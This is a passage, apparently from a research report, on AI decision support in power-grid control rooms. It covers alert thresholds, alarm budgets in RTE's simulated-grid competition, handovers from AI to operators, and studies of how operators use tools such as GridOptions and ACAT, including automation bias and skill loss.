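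The researcher found the iteration manager confusing and thought it gave too much attention to a system feature that did not directly help with decisions. The engineer observed that the dashboard required active interaction, whereas earlier work had leaned towards guided workflows. That requirement could be a serious drawback in real time, when an operator may not want to manage a collection of searches.

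The engineer also questioned whether operators should have so much control over the search, since ideally the tool would find the best plan by itself once it had the right constraints. The exact method developed by Groeneveld and colleagues gives this view some support. It needed no guidance from operators, so fixing one substation after another could be unnecessary.

But that method treated the forecast as certain, and operators can't always list every constraint in advance. They may remember that a crew is working at East only when they see a plan that uses it. A better optimiser would probably reduce the number of rounds, but some would still be needed. Koster responds that operators should keep evaluating and interpreting the results as automation increases. The interviews can't settle this disagreement because neither expert compared the two approaches in use.

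No control room operators evaluated the interface. Staff shortages made their participation impractical, and Koster argues that testing a mock-up with them would have been less useful so early in development. The two experts could judge whether TenneT might be able to build the interface, but not whether operators could use it during an overload. Both also worked on the development that the design was meant to support, so their evaluation was not independent.

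Koster recommends revising the design with TenneT's own designers and researchers before testing it with operators in realistic scenarios. A useful trial would give operators the same cases with the current GridOptions and with the new interface. Researchers could measure how long operators took to reach a secure plan and whether they noticed a wrong forecast. Some cases would need to begin without warning, since a design that works for expected congestion might perform poorly in an emergency.

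### What earlier planning makes possible

The real-time pattern starts with checking existing plans, which someone must have prepared earlier. Planning earlier also lets operators use slower measures. In the example of an overload at 16:00, the operator might still be able to postpone maintenance the evening before, and could call on the slow producer until 13:00. By 15:45, only switching and emergency measures would remain.

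An early warning can therefore be useful even if the operator doesn't act on it immediately. Koster expects operators to prepare plans early but often wait until closer to real time, when the forecast is more reliable. Waiting does little harm until the deadline for a measure passes. After 13:00, an operator who was still waiting for a better forecast could no longer use the slow producer. A timeline that marked these deadlines beside each plan would help operators see how long they could safely wait.

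Many such decisions are made one to four hours ahead. Koster calls this period underexplored because it lies between the intraday and real-time patterns, although it may contain the best moment to decide. None of the three patterns describes how operators should choose which layers of a staggered plan to commit to and which to leave open.

Planning can also create options long before the day-ahead stage. RTE (2025) reports in its network development plan that it avoided additional costs by replacing the conductors on the line between Eguzon and Marmagne while reactors at the Civaux nuclear plant were shut down for their ten-yearly inspections. RTE may schedule major works up to five years ahead, but it can see producers' planned outages less than 17 months ahead. Producers can also change their schedules without RTE's agreement until three months before an outage, so planning earlier helps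 only if they keep to their plans.

The operator loses these benefits when nobody has forecast an event. Equipment failures are a partial exception, because nobody can predict which line will trip, but contingency studies cover such losses and operators may have a plan ready. The undeclared plant in the TenneT incident was harder to prepare for because it was neither a failure nor part of the forecast. The day-ahead and intraday patterns would have shown no congestion, so there would have been no plan for it.

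An earlier plan for another overload in the same region could still give the operator a first configuration to test. Koster also recommends studying several possible futures and preparing for bad ones, so that operators have a fallback when a situation escalates. But operators can't prepare for everything, and a plan that assumes the wrong output for one plant could make the situation worse, so they would have to check any plan against live measurements before using it.

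### Control that is faster than people can act

Some problems require a response within seconds, which is too fast for any of the three patterns. Protection relays, which disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment, have always worked without operator input. Automatic controllers now manage some congestion this way too.

One deployed example is NAZA, a system of zonal controllers run by the French TSO RTE. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes three layers of control. Substation protection acts in milliseconds, as a last resort to keep people and equipment safe. Area controls such as NAZA act in seconds. The control centre plans from days to minutes ahead, which gives people time to take part. These timescales are broad categories rather than measured reaction times.

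Each NAZA controller covers an area of about ten substations in the 63 and 90 kV network and relieves congestion by ordering renewable producers to reduce their output. It uses model predictive control to decide how much. The controller predicts how power flows in the area will respond to possible adjustments and calculates the best sequence. It then carries out the first adjustment, measures the result and calculates again, which lets it correct errors in its predictions.

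NAZA uses model predictive control, which doesn't require machine learning, so its record is weak evidence of how a trained agent would perform. It is more similar to the controller in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018), which also used model predictive control, with batteries as well as cuts in renewable output. That paper reported simulation results, while NAZA operates on a real grid.

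RTE (2026) reports that eight NAZA controllers were in service at the end of 2023, after an experimental phase, and that ten more followed in 2024. *Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), by the French energy regulator CRE, lists targets of ten more in each of 2025 and 2026 and 15 in each of 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets these targets, it will have 68 controllers. According to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026), Japan's Connect & Manage system, like NAZA, automatically cuts renewable output so that local grids can accept more wind and solar power with less new construction.

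#### Why RTE wants fast control

A fast controller can make it unnecessary to reduce power flows before a failure occurs. Suppose wind farms supply the 120 MW in the earlier example of two 100 MW circuits. Without a fast remedy, an operator would have to cut 20 MW in advance to meet the N-1 criterion, even if neither circuit ever tripped. A fast controller could leave all 120 MW flowing and, if one circuit failed, cut 20 MW before the other overheated.

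This supports a wider change in how RTE plans its grid. Since its 2019 development plan, RTE has accepted occasional cuts to renewable output instead of building enough capacity to carry all of it at every moment, and it says it compensates the producers. According to RTE's provisional figures, 0.52 to 0.66% of annual renewable output was lost in 2024 because of limited grid capacity, up from 0.08 to 0.16% in 2022. The French objective is 0.3%. RTE hopes that NAZA will keep the cuts as small as possible, but these totals don't show how much energy the controllers have saved.

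#### What remains for people to decide

Within its area, a NAZA controller detects the overload, chooses the cuts and sends the orders, which is delegation as defined earlier. An operator can review a cut afterwards but can't approve each one within seconds. People keep control by deciding in advance where to install the controllers and what they may do. The controllers follow set-points from the control centre, so a mistake in those settings could affect the grid before an operator had time to correct it.

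Fast control also depends on communication. In *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026) explain that the controllers receive live data and send orders over RTE's existing telecontrol network. They built two simulation platforms that combine the grid, this network and a controller to test how well the system copes with communication faults. In the two-circuit example, if an operator had already cut 20 MW, no message would need to get through after a trip. If the operator had relied on the controller instead and its order failed to arrive, the remaining circuit would stay at 120% until somebody intervened or its protection disconnected it.

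## When the AI should alert, ask or stay silent

An operator needs to know at once if an order from a fast controller fails to reach a producer, but probably not if a wind farm produces 2 MW more than planned. Most of what software could report falls between these cases, and every message takes attention away from other work.

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the AI may start or redirect an exchange. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays, mentions an early example called AIDE, which helped people explore data in a statistics package by making suggestions and following their guidance about what to do next. A statistician can ignore a poor suggestion with little harm. In a control room, a needless alarm may interrupt an operator halfway through a switching sequence, and an operator who doesn't get a needed alarm may miss their only chance to prevent an overload.

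### The alert threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz derived a rule for when software should act on a guess about what a person needs. He applied it in LookOut, a prototype added to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

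The same reasoning applies to an alert about a possible overload. There are four outcomes, because the problem is either real or not and the software either alerts the operator or stays silent. Two of them are mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *C* the cost of a needless alert, and *L* the loss from staying silent about a real problem when an alert would have helped. On average, the two choices cost:

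*alerting: (1 − p) × C*

*staying silent: p × L*

Alerting is better when *p × L* is greater than *(1 − p) × C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*alert if p > C / (C + L)*

If staying silent about a real problem is nine times as harmful as a needless alert, the AI should alert the operator when the probability of a problem is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the operator is busy and a needless alert is six times as harmful as it would otherwise be, that threshold rises to 6 / (6 + 9), or 0.4. Software that estimated a 25% chance of an overload would therefore alert an operator on a quiet night but not during another emergency.

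Time pressure can also lower the threshold. Horvitz points out that a rushed user may lose more when the software fails to help. If the last chance to call on a slow producer were about to pass, the loss from staying silent might be 54 instead of 9, and the threshold would fall back to 0.1 even for the busy operator.

The threshold of 0.4 applies if only needless alerts become more disruptive when the operator is busy, but correct alerts also interrupt. Suppose that any alert to the busy operator carries a penalty of 6 and an unreported problem carries a penalty of 10. Alerting about a real problem then reduces the penalty by only 4, so the threshold is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. In the quiet case, where any alert carries a penalty of 1, the threshold is still 0.1. A designer who ignored the penalty for correct alerts would interrupt busy operators too often.

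Software can also wait for a better moment to interrupt. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when an email was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. In a control room, an alert about an overload two hours away could wait three minutes while an operator finished a switching sequence. The delay would avoid most of the disruption and leave the warning almost as useful.

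### Asking a question

LookOut's middle option was to ask. Horvitz reasoned that a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but that when the person does want help, asking first is less useful than acting at once. The table gives invented penalties for the busy operator.

| Software's choice | Cost if the problem is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 9 | 0 |
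| Ask a question | 5 | 1 |
| Raise an alarm | 0 | 6 |

When nothing is wrong, a question causes little disruption because it can sit at the edge of the screen until the operator has a moment. When the problem is real, waiting for the answer takes valuable time. With these values, silence is best when the probability of a real problem is below 0.2, a question is best between 0.2 and 0.5, and an alarm is best above 0.5. If the software could not ask, it would stay silent up to 0.4, so asking replaces silence between 0.2 and 0.4 and an alarm between 0.4 and 0.5.

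If an operator took so long to answer that asking about a real problem carried a penalty of 8, asking would never be the best choice, however likely the problem was.

In the TenneT incident, the software could have asked: "This plant declared 0 MW but its meter reads 70 MW. Is it running a test?" LookOut asked people what they wanted, but this question would also give the software a fact it lacked. An operator who had just spoken to the plant could answer in a second. If nobody answered, the software should recalculate the probability as the loading rose and turn the question into an alarm once the probability passed the higher threshold. It should not withdraw the question after a while, the way LookOut did.

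### What the rule cannot supply

The arithmetic is simple but needs reliable probabilities. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and its users supplied more examples every day. Serious unforecast overloads are much rarer, so a TSO would have few cases for estimating or checking probabilities. If a tool with an alert threshold of 10% gives a 5% probability to events that happen 15% of the time, it will stay silent when it should alert, and operators will see no sign of the error until one of the events occurs.

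To use the rule, people also have to agree on how bad each outcome is. An operator who is interrupted all night may rate interruptions as worse than a manager would, since the manager would have to explain a blackout. LookOut let each user set these ratings or the thresholds. With personal settings in a control room, the same warning could appear on one shift but not on the next, so the TSO would probably want to at least set limits on those settings.

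Finally, the rule treats each alert separately. At a threshold of 0.1, an alert that only just passes will be false nine times out of ten. That is acceptable if missing a real problem is nine times as bad as a false alert, but operators who have dismissed nine false alerts may not read the tenth. The harm of a false alert therefore includes its effect on whether operators read later ones.

### Alarms on a limited budget

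Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, addressed this accumulating burden by rationing alarms. They built the limit into the 2021 edition of RTE's competition on simulated grids, which had 100 participants. When an agent had little confidence that its actions would work, it could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The alarm was meant to warn an operator early enough to take over before the agent failed.

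The competition represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

How much the agent loses by raising an alarm therefore depends on how many points it has left. It loses almost nothing when the budget is full, because the budget can't grow any further. But if only one point remains, a needless alarm leaves the agent unable to warn anybody for 16 hours.

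#### How the scoring worked

An agent received 100 points for its alarms if it completed a scenario without a blackout. If it failed, only an alarm sent between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand counted. The researchers considered anything later too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything earlier too unselective. An agent that failed without a valid alarm received −200 points. For a valid alarm, the published scores fit this formula:

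*score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) / 25)²] × area factor*

The area factor is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. The paper's printed formula omits the square, but that version doesn't produce the scores in its results table.

| Warning before failure | Score, right area | Score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
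| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |

If an agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of operating the grid the other 70%, so an agent couldn't win just by predicting its own failures.

#### What happened in the competition

The agents faced 24 week-long scenarios in which a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The two best agents each got through 16 scenarios without a blackout. In the eight scenarios that each failed, the winner sent five valid alarms and the runner-up sent four.

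Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. A random choice among three areas would be right a third of the time, but nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance. Still, an operator who searched the area they named would usually have started in the wrong place.

The winner also used the operator's attention more carefully. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up, and for only 1.5% of the time was its budget too low to send one, compared with 10%. Before sending an alarm, the winner looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload. The runner-up relied more on simple rules that reacted to any overload, so it used up budget on alarms for problems it could have solved itself.

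Marot and colleagues then tested a simple alarm rule with two other agents, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions. Both failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The rule sent an alarm whenever a line was disconnected and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning of 14 of the first agent's failures but only 10 of the second's. When the researchers added a simulation of possible line losses, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

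A more capable agent can be harder to supervise. If an agent does nothing, an overload on a weakened grid usually leads to failure, so it is easy to tell when to raise an alarm. A better agent resolves many of those overloads, and its remaining failures have less obvious causes. The researchers suggest training a model to predict when an alarm is needed, because fixed rules worked less well for the better agent.

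#### What a simulated operator leaves out

The competition tested whether agents could send an alarm at a useful time, but no human operator received the alarm or tried to save the grid. The agent carried on until it succeeded or failed. The 35-minute target was the researchers' judgement of how long an operator would need, and they said future competitions might adjust it.

The budget is also much simpler than a person's attention. It recovered at the same rate whether or not the grid was in trouble, and a useful alarm reduced it as much as a useless one. In a real control room, a correct warning might make operators more willing to listen to the next. An alarm that named the wrong area might use up far more than one point of attention, because the operator would lose time there. A trial with operators in a training simulator could measure these effects.

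### Hypervision: from alarms to tasks

Even when alarms are well timed, the operator still has to work out which ones belong together. In their design for a grid assistant, Marot and colleagues use "supervision" to describe the usual arrangement, in which applications display their information and alarms separately and the operator has to connect and rank them. They propose "hypervision", in which software groups related information into tasks on a single interface.

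In the TenneT incident, the rising loading, the alarms at 120%, the congestion missing from the forecast and the two redispatch tickets could all have appeared under one task. The task would show the problem, its priority and the time left to solve it, along with related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. It would also record the operator's decision.

The software would also track progress, so that the operator could leave a task and return to it. For example, while waiting for a producer to reply, the operator could deal with a second overload. The first task would stay open and show that part of the grid still lacked N-1 security, which some operators now have to remember themselves. A regional operator could pass a task, with its history, to a senior operator.

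Operators could create, edit and reorder tasks. Marot and colleagues consider this important because automatic ranking can be biased. For example, if the software ranked a 105% overload above a 102% overload, an operator who knew the line at 102% was an underground cable with poor cooling could reverse the order.

The proposed assistant would communicate in both directions, asking for clarification when a request was ambiguous. When it was uncertain, it would give the likely reason, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. In tense situations it would interrupt less often, use fewer words and be easier to dismiss. After an operator acted, it would report what happened on the grid, since operators often get little feedback on the results of their decisions. Marot and colleagues mention Clippy, Microsoft's animated office assistant, as an example of how a badly designed helper can disrupt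 and frustrate people.

To illustrate the difficulty, Marot and colleagues describe an operator who starts work at 7:00. One forecast shows that an incident in area 1 could cause overloads at about 9:00, and three remedies would be available after the incident. Another shows a possible incident in area 2 at about 8:30. The only remedy for that one is preventive, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. Marot and colleagues don't offer a solution, but the alert threshold suggests one. If the software stayed silent about area 2, the operator would lose the only remedy, so it should alert the operator immediately unless the incident is very unlikely. The alert about area 1 can wait for a better forecast, and in their example the problem there might have disappeared by 8:00.

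Hypervision remains a design proposal, and Marot and colleagues report no test of it. In 2025 Koster described it as a vision far beyond what was feasible in daily operations, although TenneT and other TSOs had begun to work out how AI might fit into it. The open-source program Operator Fabric could already serve as the shared interface. But displaying tasks is easier than deciding what belongs in each one, and that decision determines what operators see first.

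### Who knows what the right information is?

Nobody can know in advance which information will be right, who will need it or when, because that depends on the circumstances and on what the operator is doing. Hollnagel and Woods's warning about hindsight therefore applies to the goal that supporters of hypervision often state, of bringing the right information to the right person at the right time.

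Hollnagel (2005) points out that a system has to work in conditions that its designers only partly knew when they built it. This is a problem for the alert threshold because software can compare an event's probability with a threshold only if somebody has included that type of event in the model. If the designers had never considered that a plant might run after declaring zero output, the software would have no probability for that event to compare with the threshold.

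Koster replies that software should summarise and rank information but keep all the underlying data within reach. Operators could decide for themselves when to open a summary, trace each figure back to its source and check the software's conclusion. Koster thinks software may eventually learn to anticipate what operators need, but that this would probably take decades of data on how they work.

This answers much of the objection, but available data is useful only if something prompts the operator to look at it. At TenneT, the prompt was the conflict between the live loading and the forecast. A summary that combined the two into one "best estimate" would have hidden that conflict, even if both original figures were a click away. The summary should therefore show disagreements between sources as well as its conclusions. It would also help to list what the software left out, for example 40 producers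 excluded because their declared output was zero.

Keeping everything accessible can also add work, because an operator who distrusts the summary and checks every figure has to read both the summary and the original data. Under time pressure, most operators would probably rely on the summary, so the original data would be most useful in quiet periods and in reviews after an incident.

### The operator's side of the exchange

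Operators also need to be able to start and redirect exchanges. Koster writes that they must be able to query, override or redirect an AI. Two of Horvitz's 12 design principles are that people should be able to start or stop an automated service easily and to refine its results. He includes them partly because software will sometimes misjudge when it is needed, and people must be able to correct the mistake quickly.

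**Querying** means asking for information or a calculation. An operator who sees a plan to open a coupler might ask what would happen if the wind rose by 20%. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents an interface that lets AI agents run power-system simulations at a person's request, which is a first step towards querying for TSOs. The paper also requires such systems to record their actions and set people's access by role. It outlines how to evaluate these systems but does not yet show that they are reliable in a control room.

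An operator can **constrain** what the AI may propose, for example by excluding a substation until 15:00. GridOptions doesn't yet allow this. If a constraint makes the problem unsolvable, the software should report which one prevents a solution instead of relaxing it without telling the operator. The operator might then find that postponing one maintenance job by half an hour would permit a good plan.

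**Overriding** means rejecting advice or stopping an action. This is simple with GridOptions because the operator can ignore its advice. If an AI carried out switching itself, stopping it partway could be risky, because a sequence of four actions may be safe at the beginning and the end but leave a line overloaded after the second. The screen would need to show where the operator could stop safely, or how to return to the starting configuration.

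**Asking for alternatives** is useful when an operator dislikes a plan but can't say exactly why. The next plan on a ranked list may differ by a single switch and have the same weakness. Asking for a plan that uses other substations or includes redispatch is more likely to produce something new.

Software could learn from these responses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* says that an assistant should learn from both the operator's feedback and the operator's actions. Actions can be misleading, though. LookOut treated a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time. A similar program in a control room might conclude that a warning was unimportant because the operator ignored it, when the operator was dealing with a worse problem. Separate buttons for "already known", "not a problem" and "remind me later"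 would give the program better evidence with one click.

### When the AI gives up too late

A handover from AI to operator is the most demanding exchange because the operator has to understand the problem while taking over the work. In the competition, the two best agents had seven failures without a valid alarm. In six of them, the last alarm came too late, 10 minutes before the blackout, and in the other it came 75 minutes before.

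Suppose an operator needs five minutes to see what the AI has changed, ten to find and test a remedy, and five to check for crews and complete the switching. A 35-minute warning leaves 15 minutes to spare, but with a 10-minute warning, the grid fails while the operator is still finding and testing a remedy.

By the time an AI hands over control, it may have made the operator's task harder. In one January scenario, the runner-up used up its alarm budget more than an hour before the failure. It then made a long series of switching changes that took the grid far from its normal configuration. The researchers judged that it was choosing actions without clear direction. An operator who took over near the end would have faced an unfamiliar grid, where the usual remedies might not work. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and failed only near the end of the week, after sending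 a valid alarm.

Agents tend to warn late if they send an alarm only when they have run out of solutions. The winner planned at most four steps (20 minutes) ahead and stayed silent as long as it could find a sequence that seemed to work. To give 35 minutes of warning, an agent would have to detect that its options were running low before they ran out. It could send a warning when only two effective remedies remained, or when it had moved the grid more than a set number of switching actions away from normal. No published test with operators has included either trigger.

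The AI could phrase an early warning as a question, such as "Two remedies are left in area 2. Do you want to take over?" The operator could take over, or let the AI continue but forbid further switching at one substation. The message should include the changes the AI has made since the operator last checked, the remedies it has tried and the time remaining.

The operator and the AI also need to know when control passes between them. If the AI stops acting as soon as it sends the message, nobody is managing the overload until the operator responds. If it keeps switching after the operator has begun a study, the study will no longer match the grid. One solution is for the AI to keep managing the overload until the operator explicitly accepts the handover, and then make no changes unless the operator asks.

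## What operators do with AI advice

An operator who can reject any proposal may still approve a bad one or replace a good one with something worse. How much control the operator has depends partly on how they treat the AI's advice. There is little direct evidence from grid control, and it comes mainly from one study of GridOptions with eight operators and one of an American prototype with a single participant.

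### GridOptions with eight operators

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the deployed version of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 short tasks in a separate session in TenneT's control room, and nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

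The researchers then chose three of the eight for a second session, two who had done very well in the first and one who had done less well. The three carried out broader tasks while the researchers recorded how they used the tool. Afterwards, the three rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the short tasks | 90 | 8 |
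| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the use that the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The eight operators are the tool's entire user group, so the first two scores describe that group well. The other four scores are much weaker evidence, because they come from three people, two of them picked for their skill with the tool. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool performs on a difficult shift. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help them.

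In the recordings, operators follow a sequence of 20 steps. They pick a day and a forecast version, find the congested hours and the overloaded equipment, and then review the proposed plans in the same kinds of view. No step has them compare the forecast with another source or test a plan of their own. Their steps matched the designers' expectations perfectly, so they used the tool as intended, but this doesn't show that they would notice a wrong forecast.

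Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, opening the substation drawing and reading the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This saves time with a familiar plan, but an operator who skips the drawing could miss a switch that developers have changed since the operator last used the plan.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, and that a high workload might also have changed the results. The study therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they can tell when not to use it.

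### ACAT with one engineer

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested a prototype called the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which uses a neural network to recommend corrective actions when a contingency study finds a problem. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the only participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time control room operation. The pandemic and the time required had made it hard to recruit working operators.

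A longer account of the experiment, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), gives results for seven scenarios on a simulated grid. After a day that included training, the engineer solved each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days. He could use an operations manual throughout. The researchers measured how long he took, how much he changed the grid (the action penalty), how far the grid remained outside its limits, and his heart rate, trust and workload.

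The table leaves out one easy scenario that he solved from memory when ACAT was available. Trials lasted about ten minutes, so the times appear to be in seconds.

| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy: line overloads in the west | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
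| Medium: transformer loss in the south | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium: line loss in the north | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Medium: transformer loss in the west | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: risk of a total blackout | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of these six scenarios, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Practice also makes the comparison less reliable. When he repeated the high-voltage scenario without ACAT, his action penalty was 296, the same as with it, so the earlier rise from 77 to 296 may reflect a new approach of his own.

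The engineer avoided ACAT in many scenarios. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself, partly because ACAT identified places by number while operators know substations by name. ACAT also recommended cutting off customers too often, which operators treat as a last resort, and it didn't propose switching lines or starting idle plants. The engineer knew enough to reject this advice, and he solved every scenario without cutting anyone off.

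His trust in ACAT was correspondingly low, averaging between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual's procedures. In the first scenario he had rated the two about equally for reliability, competence and understandability, but ACAT's ratings soon fell. They stayed low even in the hard scenario, where the contingency software found no solution and he had only ACAT and the procedures to rely on.

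The researchers conclude that ACAT objectively helped in the two scenarios where he changed the grid less with it. That may be too generous, because practice could explain the improvement in the southern transformer scenario, which he had already solved without ACAT. The western overloads are more convincing evidence because he met them with ACAT first, but that comparison still rests on one trial with ACAT and one without.

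A study with one participant can reveal that a tool labels substations in a way operators can't readily use, but it can't show how often operators would follow ACAT, whether they would correctly judge which advice to reject, or whether the tool would improve a control room's results. The engineer also said he had seen too little of ACAT to judge its reliability. An operator who had used it for a year might ignore its advice less often, or might have better reasons for ignoring it.

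### Measuring what operators notice

Researchers could learn more by both asking operators what they think of a tool and measuring what they know while they work. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how PNNL did this with staff from four utilities in its simulated control room. During an exercise, a trainer asked the operators what had changed, how they would describe the state of the grid, and how they expected it to develop. The trainer then rated their situation awareness from 1 to 5.

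These questions covered only part of the operators' thinking. The operators quickly moved from describing the grid to planning what to do, and they mentioned operating limits and events that might upset their plans. An operator may describe an overload perfectly and still not know how to fix it, so a study of AI advice should ask operators both what is happening on the grid and what they would do about it.

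PNNL's current training project adds a record of the displays each person opens after an event. Researchers compare this record with the best sequence for that event:

*content accuracy = matching steps / (matching + extra + missing steps)*

Suppose the best sequence is to open the forecast, the grid map, a contingency study and the maintenance schedule. An operator instead opens the map, the alarm list and the study. Two steps match, one is extra and two are missing, so content accuracy is 2 / 5, or 40%. A separate score measures the order of the matching steps. None of this work tested AI advice, but the same measure could show whether operators stop opening the forecast or the maintenance schedule once an AI gives them a finished plan.

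AI4REALNET has prepared a broader evaluation with 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and procedures for assessing workload, trust and user experience, according to CORDIS. A project paper published in April 2026 still described evaluation studies of its learning support as future work.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the AI missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. An operator may follow wrong advice, for example by approving a plan based on a plant's declared 0 MW when its meter reads 70 MW. An operator may also miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The right to veto advice doesn't protect against this second kind of error, since there is no advice to reject.

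A veto also helps least when the operator doesn't know how to handle the problem. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that people who are very uncertain about a decision gain little understanding from a recommendation, and so have little choice but to rely on it. The ACAT engineer could dismiss the advice to cut off customers because he knew other ways to solve the problem, but a novice might have followed it.

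Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that a good system's errors are harder to recognise than a poor one's. ACAT's advice looked odd to anyone who knew the procedures, but a plan with a predicted loading of 97% based on a wrong forecast looks much like a correct one.

In congestion management, an operator can check an AI's switching plan without understanding the neural network behind it, because a conventional load-flow calculation shows what the plan would do. Operators are still useful for checking the calculation's inputs and anything it leaves out, if they have the time and habit of doing so. Zinsli and colleagues' claim that people are unsuited to supervising AI or evaluating its recommendations is therefore too sweeping for this task.

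Operators can rely on AI too much or too little. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who trusts AI too much in an emergency and fails to intervene manually, so a congested line sets off a cascade. They note that an operator who trusts it too little doesn't benefit from what it can do. The aim is for operators to rely on good advice and reject bad advice, but average trust scores can't measure whether they do. A score of 69 could come from operators who judge each plan well or from operators who are mildly positive about all of them.

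#### The effect of time pressure

Time pressure could push operators toward either following AI advice or ignoring it. If checking the advice takes longer than solving the problem, they will probably ignore the tool, as the ACAT engineer often did. He said operators would not have time to translate the tool's numbering in an emergency, and his manual required action within 15 minutes for the most serious voltage problems.

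Operators may accept whatever the AI offers when they lack the time to devise a remedy themselves. Suppose an overload must end within 15 minutes and switching takes five, which leaves ten minutes to settle on a plan. An operator who needs 12 minutes to devise a plan, but only four to check the AI's, has time only for the check. If the check took 11 minutes, the operator would have to act on an unchecked plan or turn to an emergency measure.

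This argument predicts what a rushed operator might do, but neither grid study tested it. The GridOptions operators reported no time pressure. The ACAT trials were timed, but they took place in a simulator with no customers at risk and no second emergency, and the engineer's familiarity with the scenarios changed during them. A useful experiment would give working operators good and bad advice under long and short deadlines and count how often they accepted each kind.

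### Losing track of the grid

Operators may also become worse at judging advice because they no longer follow the grid closely. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 paper is an early source on the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people monitoring automation have low situation awareness and perform badly when they have to take over. The National Academies attribute the problem to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, too little feedback from the system, and lower engagement in the work.

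After the AI hands over control, the operator has to work out what it switched and what will happen next, most of which they would already know if they had done the switching themselves.

The research suggests that more automation usually improves performance while it works, but people then depend on it more and may do worse when it fails. Greater reliability doesn't remove the problem, because people have less reason to watch a system that seldom goes wrong. They are also most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, which would include a forecast error that raises no alarm.

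The National Academies conclude that people benefit most, and lose the least awareness, when AI helps them gather and understand information. Advice on what to do can also help if people can easily see the basis for it, though it may bias their decision. People lose the most awareness when AI performs a whole task, from gathering information to acting on it. Keeping a person involved in part of the task is better than full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

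GridOptions is somewhere in the middle, since operators still choose a plan and arrange the switching. Most of the research behind these conclusions used simulated tasks, and operators who have worked on one grid for years may stay aware for longer. But they also have other work to do, which in the experiments made people more likely to stop watching the automation.

### Losing the skill to disagree

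An operator can follow the grid closely and still lack an alternative to the AI's plan. If TenneT's operators now mostly choose from GridOptions' list, they get less practice at devising plans themselves. Experienced operators may lose some of this skill, and new operators may never acquire it.

*A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling et al., 2026) compares such advice to a mathematics teacher just telling students the answer. Students may pick up something by accident, but they don't learn to solve the next problem. The comparison fits opaque recommendations best. GridOptions shows the loadings and switching behind each plan, so an attentive operator could learn from it.

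Zinsli and colleagues propose assessing this risk before designing the interface. A team lists each part of a task, the knowledge it requires and how people acquire that knowledge, then considers how each proposed AI function would change the person's work. The team rates knowledge use as high if people would use the knowledge continuously, medium if occasionally and low if rarely. A separate rating covers whether people would still gain experience, reflect on it and test new ideas.

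The method's example is an invented heating company, so it is not evidence that the method prevents skill loss, but the method does help make the choice concrete. For GridOptions, comparing plans would probably rate high and devising them low or medium. Automating telephone calls to producers would not change how operators devise plans, although they might learn less about how producers behave. A TSO could accept a low rating for work that operators will never need to do by hand, but they do need to devise a remedy themselves when the tool's forecast is wrong.

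### What a veto is worth

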